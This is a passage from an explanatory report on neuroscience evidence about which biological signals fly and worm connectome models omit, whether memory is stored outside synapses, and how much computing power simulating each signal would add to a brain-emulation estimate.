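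Another paper from the same laboratory, *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), compared the overall shape of the two maps. The neurons with the most wired connections were mostly not the ones with the most measured signals, and only one pair, AVEL and AVER, belonged to the core of both networks. The Transmitter reports that the groups of neurons wired together also mostly differed from the groups that respond together, except in the worm's throat. This doesn't contradict Creamer's result, because a signal can pass through several connections in a row, so the pattern of responses needn't match the pattern of direct connections.

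### Predicting when a fly will feed

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of about 127,000 neurons in the fruit fly's brain. When a model neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Most of the model's settings came from earlier measurements, and the team adjusted only one number, which sets how much each synapse changes the voltage.

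The model leaves out gap junctions, long-range neuropeptides, the fly's internal state and the shapes of its neurons. It also assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it. Even so, 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test were correct.

Most of those tests concerned feeding. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest part. The team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model.

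| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types had no effect, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model also correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that caused movement, with only one false alarm, which is better evidence than its overall accuracy. Outside this experiment, 84% of its predictions were correct.

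Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the effect of the second group. The model's results also depended on the actual pattern of connections. With the real wiring, activating the sugar sensors always activated MN9, but after the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 became active in only one of 100 simulations.

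A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model doesn't reproduce this effect. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which would release the feeding circuit from inhibition. The model's neurons are silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to remove. Giving some neurons a higher resting activity might be enough to fix this.

The other cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies, but the model predicted that it would have little effect. The team suspected that Usnea cells work by releasing peptides. When they reduced, only in those cells, an enzyme that neurons need to make peptides, the flies behaved as if the cells were silent. Here, the wrong prediction does seem to have come from a chemical signal missing from the model.

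Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do poorly on circuits with a lot of neuromodulation. Feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch, so the model's success with them is weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on mood, memory or time of day.

### Training a model to see motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from the wiring of 64 cell types that help the fly detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 adjustable parameters, because cells of the same type share their settings. It leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation.

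The team set these numbers by training the model to detect motion in videos, not by fitting them to recordings of neurons, and then checked whether the model's neurons behaved like real ones. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, these ten versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. One cell type, Tm4, responded incorrectly to brief flashes.

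With random settings, the same wiring still predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark, but it poorly predicted which direction of motion the cell prefers. The wiring therefore determines some properties of a cell almost by itself, while others depend on numbers that the wiring diagram doesn't contain.

Even training didn't always determine those numbers. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 versions it did the same, in others it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. Errors on the motion task were only 0.4% larger in the versions with the direction reversed than in the correct ones. Two networks with the same wiring and almost the same performance can therefore differ in which direction a cell type responds to.

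Later measurements also show mixed success. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, compared predictions from the wiring with the visual responses of 91 fly cell types. The predictions were accurate for the angle of line or edge that a cell responds to most strongly, but surprisingly poor for how much of the visual field it responds to. Electrical synapses might explain this, since they can spread a response to neighbouring cells. But Currier and Clandinin also found that strong connections had a disproportionately large effect, so a model that only adds up synapses might make wrong predictions even if the wiring diagram left out no signals.

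### What brain models still omit

The fly results have made some researchers optimistic. *Linking structure and function* (2025) says that fly wiring maps already show that function can be predicted from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, although Shiu is one of them. They write in their review that inferring function directly from structure is still an unsolved problem, and that no current model does well on all ten features they rated.

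Their minimum standard for an emulation includes interacting neuromodulators, changing synapses, neurons divided into compartments, and possibly glia. Current models usually have simple neurons and few or no neuromodulators. OpenWorm, a long-running project to simulate the whole worm, had to estimate the properties of many ion channels from those of other species, because researchers had recorded only a few in the worm.

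Realistic behaviour is not enough to show that a model has the right parts. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons that controls the body of a virtual fly. The team fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

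Experiments that stimulate or silence particular neurons test a model much better than checking its behaviour alone, because they can show when the model produces the right behaviour for the wrong reasons.

### Why predictions fail

A wrong prediction could mean that the model lacks a signal, that its synapses have the wrong strengths, or that the recordings are too poor to judge it. All three probably contribute, but the evidence for unknown strengths is especially strong. Lappalainen and colleagues tested their effect in artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, where missing chemical signals could not explain a mismatch. They trained a second network on the same task, giving it the same connections but not their strengths. The typical correlation between the activity of matching units was only 0.38 when each network had 80% of the possible connections, and 0.85 when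 each had 10%. When the second network also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases.

A model can fail badly even when its wiring diagram is complete and synapses are the only signals. A model of a real brain can also get the sign of a connection wrong, treating excitation as inhibition. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. A simulation could correct this particular mistake by changing the connection's sign from negative to positive, without representing the peptide.

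Recording problems are harder to separate from missing signals. Randi and colleagues had to hold their engineered worms still, and even when free to move, the worms crawled at less than a fifth of normal speed. The worms' responses also varied between trials and between animals. Some of that variation may be noise, but some may come from hunger, arousal or past experience, which often act through chemicals that the models leave out. Repeating the experiment in worms in a known state, such as hunger, would help to distinguish these effects from noise.

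None of these failures shows that a simulation needs more computing power. The trained and random versions of the fly's visual system perform exactly the same operations, but only the trained ones reliably predict the direction of motion that cells prefer, because the random ones have the wrong values for 734 parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can already simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system, and that the main obstacle to better models is a lack of data.

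Some of the missing information would still take extra computing to use. If each of the worm's 31,000 short-range peptide connections took as much computing as a synaptic connection, a simulation that included them would need about 14 times as much computing. But many of those connections share the same peptides, so, as in the mouse cortex, a model might not have to compute each one separately. The wrong prediction about Usnea suggests that the fly model needs a peptide there, but it doesn't show whether representing that peptide would take one extra number or thousands.

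## Do cells store information outside their synaptic weights?

In most models of the brain, everything an animal learns is stored in the strengths of its synapses. Supporters of molecular memory think neurons also keep some of it in their own molecules. In the modest version of this idea, a neuron holds a few slowly changing quantities besides its synaptic weights, like the hidden variables in Benna and Fusi's model of synapses. This would add a few operations to a simulation of each cell or synapse. In the ambitious version, a neuron stores many facts in its molecules and calculates with them, which could add a great many operations.

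### A cell that learns an interval

If a sound always comes half a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. It has learned the delay between the two events as well as the link. The blink depends on Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. These cells normally fire 40 to 80 spikes per second, which inhibits the neurons that produce the blink. After training, the sound makes the Purkinje cells pause at the right moment, and the eye closes.

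In the usual explanation, only synaptic weights store what is learned. Purkinje cells get most of their input from parallel fibres, the axons of tiny neurons called granule cells. In the model in *A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum* (2007), the sound sets off a sequence in which different granule cells are active at different moments, so the set of active cells indicates how much time has passed. The puff weakens the synapses of whichever granule cells are active when it arrives, which stores its timing in the weights. The next time the sequence runs, the Purkinje cell gets less input at that moment and fires less.

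Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, bypassed that sequence in ferrets that had no working forebrain. They replaced the sound with evenly spaced electrical pulses delivered directly to the parallel fibres, and the puff with stimulation of the climbing fibre, the single axon that brings each Purkinje cell the signal from the eye. Because the pulses never varied, they gave no information about when the second stimulus would come. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time, even when a drug blocked the inhibitory neurons around them.

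*Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) examined individual trials. The pause was usually a single long gap between two spikes. Its start and end times were both proportional to the trained interval but varied almost independently of each other from trial to trial, which suggests that the cell reads the stored interval twice. The first pulse was enough to trigger the pause, which was the same whether the pulses lasted 20 milliseconds or several hundred, and whether they came 50 or 500 times a second.

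The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel takes this as evidence of a memory inside the cell. He argues that a synaptic weight doesn't represent a duration, so if the input contains no information about the interval, something else in the Purkinje cell must store it. Blocking the metabotropic receptor mGluR7 abolishes the pause, so the search for the molecule could start with the reactions this receptor triggers. In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel also argues that the brain calculates with stored facts, and that the symbols it uses must be molecules because it creates them so quickly.

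The main rival explanation is that the electrical pulses started a timed sequence in the network. Spikes can travel backwards along the parallel fibres, and the fibres also excite inhibitory neurons that might respond after different delays. Gallistel and colleagues reply that no known route would carry the backward spikes to other parallel fibres, and that delayed inhibition wouldn't explain why the pause persists under a drug that blocks inhibition but not under one that blocks mGluR7, a glutamate receptor. These are good replies, though the first holds only if no such route remains undiscovered. The reanalysis also isn't independent support, since it used data from the same Swedish laboratory and shared several authors with the 2014 paper. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) lists both timing by networks and timing by Purkinje cells, and the cerebellum may well use both.

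Even if Gallistel is right about where the memory is, the memory needn't be large. Blink training works with intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds. If a cell could distinguish durations that differ by 20%, it could tell apart about 16 durations in that range, which takes 4 bits to store. A simulation could store the interval as one number and count down from it.

But the cell might store more than one interval. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) propose that each synapse records its own interval chemically. A Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 parallel fibres, so it could hold up to 800,000 bits this way. That would be a lot of storage outside the weights, but each synapse would still do something very simple.

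### RNA from trained sea slugs

A more startling claim came from David Glanzman's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The team gave sea slugs a series of electric shocks to the tail on two consecutive days. Afterwards, a light touch made the slugs withdraw their siphon, a small breathing tube, for much longer than usual. The team then extracted RNA from the slugs' nervous systems, injected it into untrained slugs and tested the recipients a day later.

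| Sea slugs | Number | Average withdrawal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31 | 1.2 |
| Trained with shocks | 34 | 56.4 |
| Injected with RNA from untrained slugs | 7 | 5.4 |
| Injected with RNA from trained slugs | 7 | 38.0 |
| The same, plus a drug that blocks DNA methylation | 7 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus only the liquid used to dissolve the drug | 3 | 35.7 |

DNA methylation attaches small chemical groups to DNA, which can change how active a gene is for a long time. According to The Scientist's *RNA Moves a Memory from One Snail to Another*, Glanzman thinks these changes store the memory and the RNA only causes them.

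The team also treated neurons in a dish with RNA from the slugs. Sensory neurons exposed to RNA from trained slugs fired 57% more spikes in response to the same current, while those exposed to RNA from untrained slugs fired 36% fewer. Motor neurons showed no such increase.

Reactions to the RNA-injection experiment were mixed. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) treats RNA as a serious candidate for storing memories, but says the molecular model still lacks a well-tested mechanism. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), which Glanzman co-wrote, calls the experiment the strongest challenge yet to the synaptic view. Tomás Ryan of Trinity College Dublin told Scientific American (*Memory Transferred between Snails, Challenging Standard Theory of How the Brain Remembers*) that the result would be "earth-shattering" if correct, but added, "I don't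 think it's right." Science News (*RNA injected from one sea slug into another may transfer memories*) reports that even scientists who doubt the synaptic theory weren't necessarily persuaded.

The result could be correct even if no memory in the ordinary sense was transferred. Sensitization makes an animal more reactive in general, and doesn't require it to remember what happened or where. RNA that made sensory neurons more excitable would have this effect, as a stimulant drug might. A better test would be to train slugs to withdraw from a touch at one spot but not at another, and then see whether recipients of their RNA made the same distinction.

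Experiments on flatworms in the 1950s and 1960s seemed to pass a test like this. James McConnell reported that worms could learn that a light meant a shock, and that other worms acquired the memory by eating trained ones or receiving their RNA. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, tried to repeat the training. The worms' responses to the light fell by 0.02 per block of training, whereas they had risen by 1.4 in an earlier experiment with the same method. A modern protocol, other pairs of stimuli, a second species and automated scoring didn't help.

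If the worms hadn't learned anything, there was no memory to transfer. Kelso and colleagues say the worms may have changed since the 1960s, or the old papers may have left out an essential detail. But the failure is hard to attribute to hostility toward molecular memory, because Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, is a leading advocate of the idea.

### Chemistry that lasts for seconds

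Animals have to connect many events that are seconds apart, but the electrical effect of a spike ends much sooner. *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry* (Bhalla, 2017) describes computer models of rat neurons that use chemical waves to recognise such sequences. Suppose four synapses sit 2 micrometres apart on a dendrite, and a wave travels between them at 2 micrometres per second. If the synapses fire in order at one-second intervals, each input arrives just as the wave does and amplifies it. If they fire in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, every input after the first misses the wave. In the detailed simulations, the chemistry could then change the neuron's firing by altering its ion channels.

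This would be computation by molecules, but it is a prediction from a model, and a living brain may be too noisy for it. At one background spike per second, each synapse would receive about five stray inputs during a five-second sequence. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* (2025), also from Bhalla's laboratory, concludes that such slow chemistry is probably more useful for changing synapses than for controlling when a neuron fires. For faster sequences, a neuron may not need chemical waves. *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* (2026) shows in a model that a dendrite's electrical properties, together with learned changes at its synapses, can also make a neuron respond more strongly to one order of inputs.

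The evidence that slow chemistry changes synapses is stronger. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, can acquire their spot in a single visit. The synapses that change may have been active seconds before or after the event that changes them. Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024) reproduced this at a single synapse in *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*. They released glutamate there with a laser and injected current into the neuron several seconds apart, and the synapse still changed.

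Something has to bridge the gap, and the obvious candidate is CaMKII, the enzyme in the switch described earlier. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* that this plasticity was severely impaired in mice whose CaMKII couldn't attach phosphate to itself normally. Chang, Nakahata and colleagues (2019) found in *Mechanisms of Ca2+/calmodulin-dependent kinase II activation in single dendritic spines* that the enzyme's activity adds up calcium signals over about 10 seconds. But Jain and colleagues saw CaMKII become active only after a delay, and at unpredictable times. The enzyme therefore seems necessary, but another molecule may mark the right synapse in the meantime.

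A model can represent that mark with one extra variable per synapse, which theorists call an eligibility trace:

new trace = decay × old trace + recent input

change in weight = learning rate × trace × signal to learn

If the trace fades with a time constant of 3 seconds, about half of it remains after 2 seconds and 14% after 6. The trace stores information outside the cell's weights, but only briefly, and the lasting result is an ordinary change in a weight.

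### Learning without neurons

*Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when jolted but stops responding if the jolts continue. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, found that extra calcium in the water improved this learning, while drugs that interfere with adding phosphate to proteins or removing it impaired the learning. One of those drugs blocks CaMKII, though it also blocks some calcium channels. Stopping the cells from making new proteins, which usually harms long-term memory in animals, made *Stentor* learn faster and remember for longer. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that when a cell divided, its daughter cells inherited the memory.

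This shows that a cell can learn without synapses, but the memory may be very simple. Rajan and colleagues think that the jolts inactivate touch receptors on the cell's surface. In that case, one number for the cell's sensitivity would explain most of the result and would work much like a synaptic weight. Describing *Stentor* probably takes at least one more number, because some slower change must last through the rest period between two series of jolts. Wood found in 1969, and Rajan and Marshall confirmed in 2025, that the cell learns to ignore the second series faster than the first, even after its response has largely recovered.

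Gershman's team has since tested whether *Stentor* can link two events. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells received a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one. Over the first ten pairs, they began to contract at the weak tap, though this response later faded. Sensitization could again explain the result, since strong taps might make a cell more responsive to any tap. Comparing these cells with others that receive the same taps unpaired would distinguish sensitization from learning the link. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes earlier conditioning experiments on similar organisms, which had mixed results.

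Human cells that aren't neurons also respond to the timing of a signal. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) engineered two cell lines to glow when a gene-control system involved in memory was active. Four separate pulses of a drug produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than one continuous pulse. This resembles the spacing effect in human learning, where spaced study works better than cramming. The drug was the only thing the cells had to remember, and a few reactions with different speeds could produce the effect. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) presents minimal genetic circuits for this kind of learning and two simpler kinds, which suggests that the spacing effect doesn't require a large computation.

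### Changing synapses changes memories

Experiments directly support the synaptic view. In 2014, Nabavi, Malinow and colleagues used light to activate axons leading to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and trained rats to fear this signal. Stimulation that weakened the synapses of those axons removed the fear, and stimulation that strengthened them brought it back. A year later, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink synapses that had recently grown in the motor cortex of mice, and the mice lost a skill they had just learned.

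A supporter of molecular memory could reply that weak synapses only block access to a memory stored elsewhere. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* cites an experiment that seems to fit this view. Ryan and colleagues chemically prevented the synaptic strengthening that normally follows fear training in rodents, and the animals appeared to have forgotten the training. The memory returned when the team activated the neurons involved in the learning.

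But the surviving memory could still have been stored in the synapses. Learning also changes which neurons connect, and those connections might remain after the added synaptic strength is gone. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) argues that a synapse is well suited to associative memory because it joins two cells. *The molecular biology of memory* (2012) adds that strengthening one synapse isn't enough to store a complex memory, which requires coordinated changes across a group of neurons. A molecule inside one cell has the same limitation unless other cells can use what it stores.

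### Gershman's division of labour

In 2023 Gershman proposed that molecules inside a neuron store a model of how hidden causes produce the signals it receives. In his theory, the neuron's synapses store a shortcut for inferring the likely causes from those signals.

Suppose that 10% of people have an illness, and that 80% of those who have it cough, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 100 people, 8 are ill and coughing and 18 are healthy and coughing, so someone with a cough has an 8 in 26 chance, or about 31%, of being ill. A doctor who has memorised the 31% doesn't need to repeat the calculation for each patient. In Gershman's theory, the molecules store the model, which here is the first three percentages, and the synapses store something like the 31%.

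Gershman's proposal could explain how a memory survives damage to synapses, because a cell that still had the model could work out the shortcut stored in them again. It is also consistent with the evidence that weakening synapses impairs recall. UPF's *Reimagining the biology of memory* lists other puzzles that Gershman hopes to explain in the same way, including memory transfer and learning by single cells, though some of those findings are in doubt.

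The theory requires much more of a cell than an eligibility trace does. A neuron with 10,000 synapses and a model of ten hidden causes might need 100,000 numbers to describe how each cause affects each input. It would also need chemical reactions to find the right numbers, combine them and adjust the synapses to match. The experiments on Purkinje cells, *Stentor* and CaMKII don't demonstrate anything on that scale.

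The Purkinje preparation could provide a first test. Researchers could stimulate one group of parallel fibres 200 milliseconds before a second group, and separately train the cell by pairing stimulation of the second group with a climbing-fibre signal 300 milliseconds later. They would then stimulate the first group alone. A pause timed for 500 milliseconds would mean that the cell had added two stored intervals, provided that the rest of the network couldn't have added them. Gallistel and colleagues cite evidence that whole animals do such arithmetic with remembered durations. If a single cell could do it too, that would be the first direct support for the ambitious form of molecular memory.

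## How much computing power would each signal add?

If every neuron kept 100,000 numbers in its molecules, as Gershman's theory might require, the brain's 10^11 neurons would hold 10^16 numbers. The computing power this adds depends on how often the numbers are updated and how many operations each update takes. At one update per second and 10 operations per update, it would be 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the baseline range. At one update per minute, with the same number of operations, it would be about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

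The same formula works for every signal outside the synapse count:

FLOP/s = independent units × updates per second × operations per update

An independent unit is a quantity that a simulation has to track separately because it can't calculate it from quantities it already has. Biologists have measured very few of the inputs below, so most of the values are assumptions, rounded to simplify the arithmetic. They are more useful for finding which inputs matter than for predicting a total. For comparison, multiplying the middle values of the baseline range gives about 10^15 FLOP/s.

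### Astrocytes

This estimate uses 2 × 10^10 astrocytes, a round number within the range of cell counts, and 10 updates per second, roughly enough to keep up with their fastest calcium signals. O'Neill and colleagues base their algorithms on two features of astrocytes that have opposite effects on the estimate. Astrocytes signal slowly, which limits the number of updates, but each one contacts thousands of synapses and so could contain thousands of units.

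| What the simulation tracks | Units | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per astrocyte | 2 × 10^10 | 100 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 compartments per astrocyte | 2 × 10^13 | 10 | 2 × 10^15 |
| One variable per synapse | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 to 10^17 |

The top row would add 2% to the middle of the baseline range, and the bottom row would add 10 to 100 times the baseline itself. The largest uncertainty is the number of independent compartments in an astrocyte, which could range from one to one per synapse. On these figures, an astrocyte has 5,000 to 50,000 synapses on average, and *A Neural-Astrocytic Network Architecture* (2018) puts the maximum at 100,000. By comparison, the number of astrocytes could be wrong by a factor of about two, and the update rate by a factor of perhaps ten.

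The calcium signals that stay in the finest branches are evidence for many compartments, but separate signals aren't always independent. If the calcium beside a synapse only follows that synapse's recent activity after a delay, a program can calculate it from a running average of the spikes. This takes a few operations per spike, which the upper part of the baseline range already allows for. The compartment needs to be counted separately only if it also responds to something else, such as noradrenaline or a neighbouring branch.

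Links between astrocyte branches could add much more computing power. In Kozachkov and colleagues' memory theory, an astrocyte that serves 1,000 neurons needs about 4,800 links per branch. With 10^14 synapses, two operations per link and 10 updates per second, the links would add about 10^19 FLOP/s. With the more realistic 25,000 synapses per astrocyte, each branch needs only about 160 links, which would add about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Both figures are above the top of the baseline range, so the links would raise the estimate substantially if the theory were true, but nobody has found them.

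Links between whole astrocytes need little computing power as long as they are local. If each cell exchanged signals with ten neighbours, at two operations per link, the network would need 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, compared with 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s if every astrocyte were linked to every other. Real astrocytes connect mainly to their neighbours, and Vedovati and colleagues argue that such local contact is an efficient way to influence neurons over a wide area.

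### Neuromodulators

A simulation can divide the brain into small cubes and track the concentration of each substance in each cube. Assume 100 substances, cubes 0.1 millimetres across, and a brain of 1.2 litres. There are then 1.2 × 10^9 cubes, and 10 updates per second at 10 operations each give

100 × 1.2 × 10^9 × 10 × 10 = 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The number of substances makes little difference. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that there were more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected about 50 more, which would raise the total to about 3 × 10^13.

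The neurons also have to respond. Suppose that each neuron combines all 100 local concentrations into a single gain 10 times a second, using one multiplication and one addition per substance. For 10^11 neurons, that takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Multiplying each neuron's input by the gain every millisecond takes another 10^14 FLOP/s. The response therefore takes about 25 times as much computation as the diffusion, and the whole system adds roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 30% of the middle baseline estimate. Zador's argument that a global signal requires little computation holds for sending the signal, but the neurons' responses account for most of the computation here.

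The size of the cubes matters more than the number of substances. Nitric oxide can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from the cell that releases it, so cubes 0.1 millimetres across suit it fairly well. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which a single release of dopamine was detectable only up to about 0.02 millimetres away, with a half-life of a tenth of a second. Cubes 0.01 millimetres across would be small enough to model this, but there would be 1,000 times as many, and the computing power needed for diffusion would rise to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The total would be the same if only ten substances needed the smaller cubes but they needed 100 updates per second.

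The coarse cubes are enough if neurons respond to the background level that many releases build up together, but a simulation needs the finer cubes if one release can change a few nearby synapses without affecting the rest. In the extreme case, where the simulation calculates a separate response for every synapse 10 times a second, using 10 operations each time, neuromodulators would take as much computing power as the bottom row of the astrocyte table.

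### Electrical synapses

Electrical synapses take a lot of computing power to simulate because a program has to update them at every time step, rather than only when a spike arrives. With one-millisecond steps, that means 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates as for a chemical synapse.

No one has a good count of the electrical synapses in the human brain, so this estimate assumes that each neuron receives current from ten others, for a total of 10^12 connections. At 4 operations per update, these connections would need 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The chemical synapses in the middle baseline estimate need a quarter as much computing, although there are 300 times as many of them and each uses 10 operations per spike. If only one neuron in ten had electrical synapses, the electrical synapses would need 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

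The allowance of 4 operations comes from a model of the inferior olive, a brainstem structure whose neurons are densely connected by gap junctions. In *BrainFrame*, Smaragdos, Chatzikonstantis and colleagues (2016) counted the operations this model needed per time step. A realistic gap junction took 12, a simplified one 4, and the rest of each neuron 859. Each time step covered 50 microseconds, which makes 20,000 steps per second, so one realistic gap junction needed 240,000 FLOP/s. The program had to update the neurons at every step, not just when they spiked, because their voltages oscillate even when they aren't firing.

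In a network of 96 neurons that were all connected to each other, gap junctions took up 57% of the arithmetic:

neurons: 859 × 96 = 82,464 operations per step

gap junctions: 12 × 96 × 96 = 110,592 operations per step

The increase from gap junctions depends on how many each neuron has and how detailed the neuron model is. Ten gap junctions would add 120 operations to the neuron's 859, an increase of only 14%. A simple spiking model that Carlsmith uses as a middle option needs 13 operations per millisecond, so adding ten simplified gap junctions, at 40 operations, would roughly quadruple the total.

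Electrical synapses add proportionally more to a brain model that needs little computing power than to one that needs a lot. Running Smaragdos and colleagues' realistic gap junctions across the whole brain would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but a model that needed that much detail would already use 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the neurons.

### Electric fields

Electric fields can be modelled with the same cubes of 0.1 millimetres. With 1,000 updates per second and 10 operations per update, this would take 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The cortical neurons described earlier followed fields best when the fields fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. Updating the cubes 100 times a second would be enough to capture fluctuations that slow, and would take about 10^12 FLOP/s.

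Sandberg and Bostrom considered a much finer grid of 1.4 × 10^12 compartments, each 0.01 millimetres across, which would take about 10 terabytes to store. With 1,000 updates per second and 10 operations per compartment at each update, the grid needs 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. They expected it to need more, about as much as a detailed electrical model of every neuron and glial cell, which they put at 10^22 FLOP/s. But even with the figures they used for that model, 10,000 updates per second and 1,000 operations per compartment, the grid needs only 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

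Ten operations per update may be too few, since the field at each point depends on currents all around it and the program may need several passes to calculate it. But a fine grid across the whole brain is unnecessary if the effects that require that detail occur only between certain pairs of neighbouring cells, as in the cerebellum. A program could instead treat each pair as directly connected, like neurons that share an electrical synapse.

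### Molecules

Carlsmith cites Bhalla's figure of a million chemical computations per second per neuron, which comes to 10^17 per second for 10^11 neurons. If each computation took ten floating-point operations, the total would be 10^18 operations per second. Part of this may already be counted in the baseline range, which includes an allowance for learning.

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are far higher. They listed levels of detail at which someone might emulate a brain and estimated the processing each would need. Each level includes the ones above it in the table, so its figure is a total rather than the amount that level adds.

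| Level of detail | Units | Updates per second | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 | 100 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^15 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolites, the small molecules of a cell's chemistry | 10^18 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 10^19 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^26 |
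| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^27 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^21 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10^43 |

(The spiking row should come to 10^19, an inconsistency that Carlsmith also noticed.)

The estimate for the metabolite level is 100 million times Bhalla's, largely because of the update rate. Sandberg and Bostrom update every metabolite 10,000 times a second. That rate suits spikes, but Bhalla describes many reactions at synapses as taking seconds. With 10 updates per second and 10 operations per update, simulating the metabolites would take 10^20 FLOP/s instead of 10^25, and simulating the proteins would take 10^21 instead of 10^26.

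Most of the remaining gap between the estimates comes from how finely they divide the cell into compartments. The metabolite-level estimate uses 10^16 compartments, or 100,000 per neuron. If one compartment per synapse were enough, with 100 substances in each, 10^14 synapses would need 10^18 FLOP/s, only ten times Bhalla's figure. Very different estimates can therefore come from fairly similar assumptions about how the cell works, combined with different assumptions about how finely a program has to simulate it.

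The experts at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report mostly expected a brain emulation to need a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolites. Two thought that modeling protein complexes might be necessary at least at first, because researchers wouldn't yet know what they could safely leave out. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2014 that he expected a mixture of levels, in which spikes might be enough for most parts of the brain but some would need more detail. He thought it less likely that anyone would need to map every protein in a brain, but called his view "strictly a hunch".

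Mixing levels of detail doesn't necessarily save much computing power. If modeling the whole brain at the metabolite level takes 10^25 FLOP/s, and only one ten-thousandth of the brain needs that level, that part would still take 10^21 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as a spiking model of the rest.

### Does slow mean cheap?

Carlsmith's argument that slow signals need little computing holds for one of the three factors in the formula, the update rate. A signal that changes ten times a second needs a hundredth as many updates as one that changes every millisecond. But there could be more than a hundred times as many slow variables, or each update could take more computation.

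Another problem with comparing speeds is that the baseline range counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second on average. A program that updates an astrocyte variable 10 times a second updates it 10 to 100 times as often as the synapse, even though the variable is slow compared with a spike, which lasts about a millisecond. One slow variable per synapse can therefore require as much computing power as the top of the baseline range.

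If a variable only fades between spikes, a program can leave it alone until the next spike and then calculate how much it has faded. With this shortcut, one such variable per synapse needs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s at 10 operations per spike, instead of 10^16 to 10^17. The shortcut fails if the variable also responds to its neighbours between spikes, as the branches do in the astrocyte memory theory.

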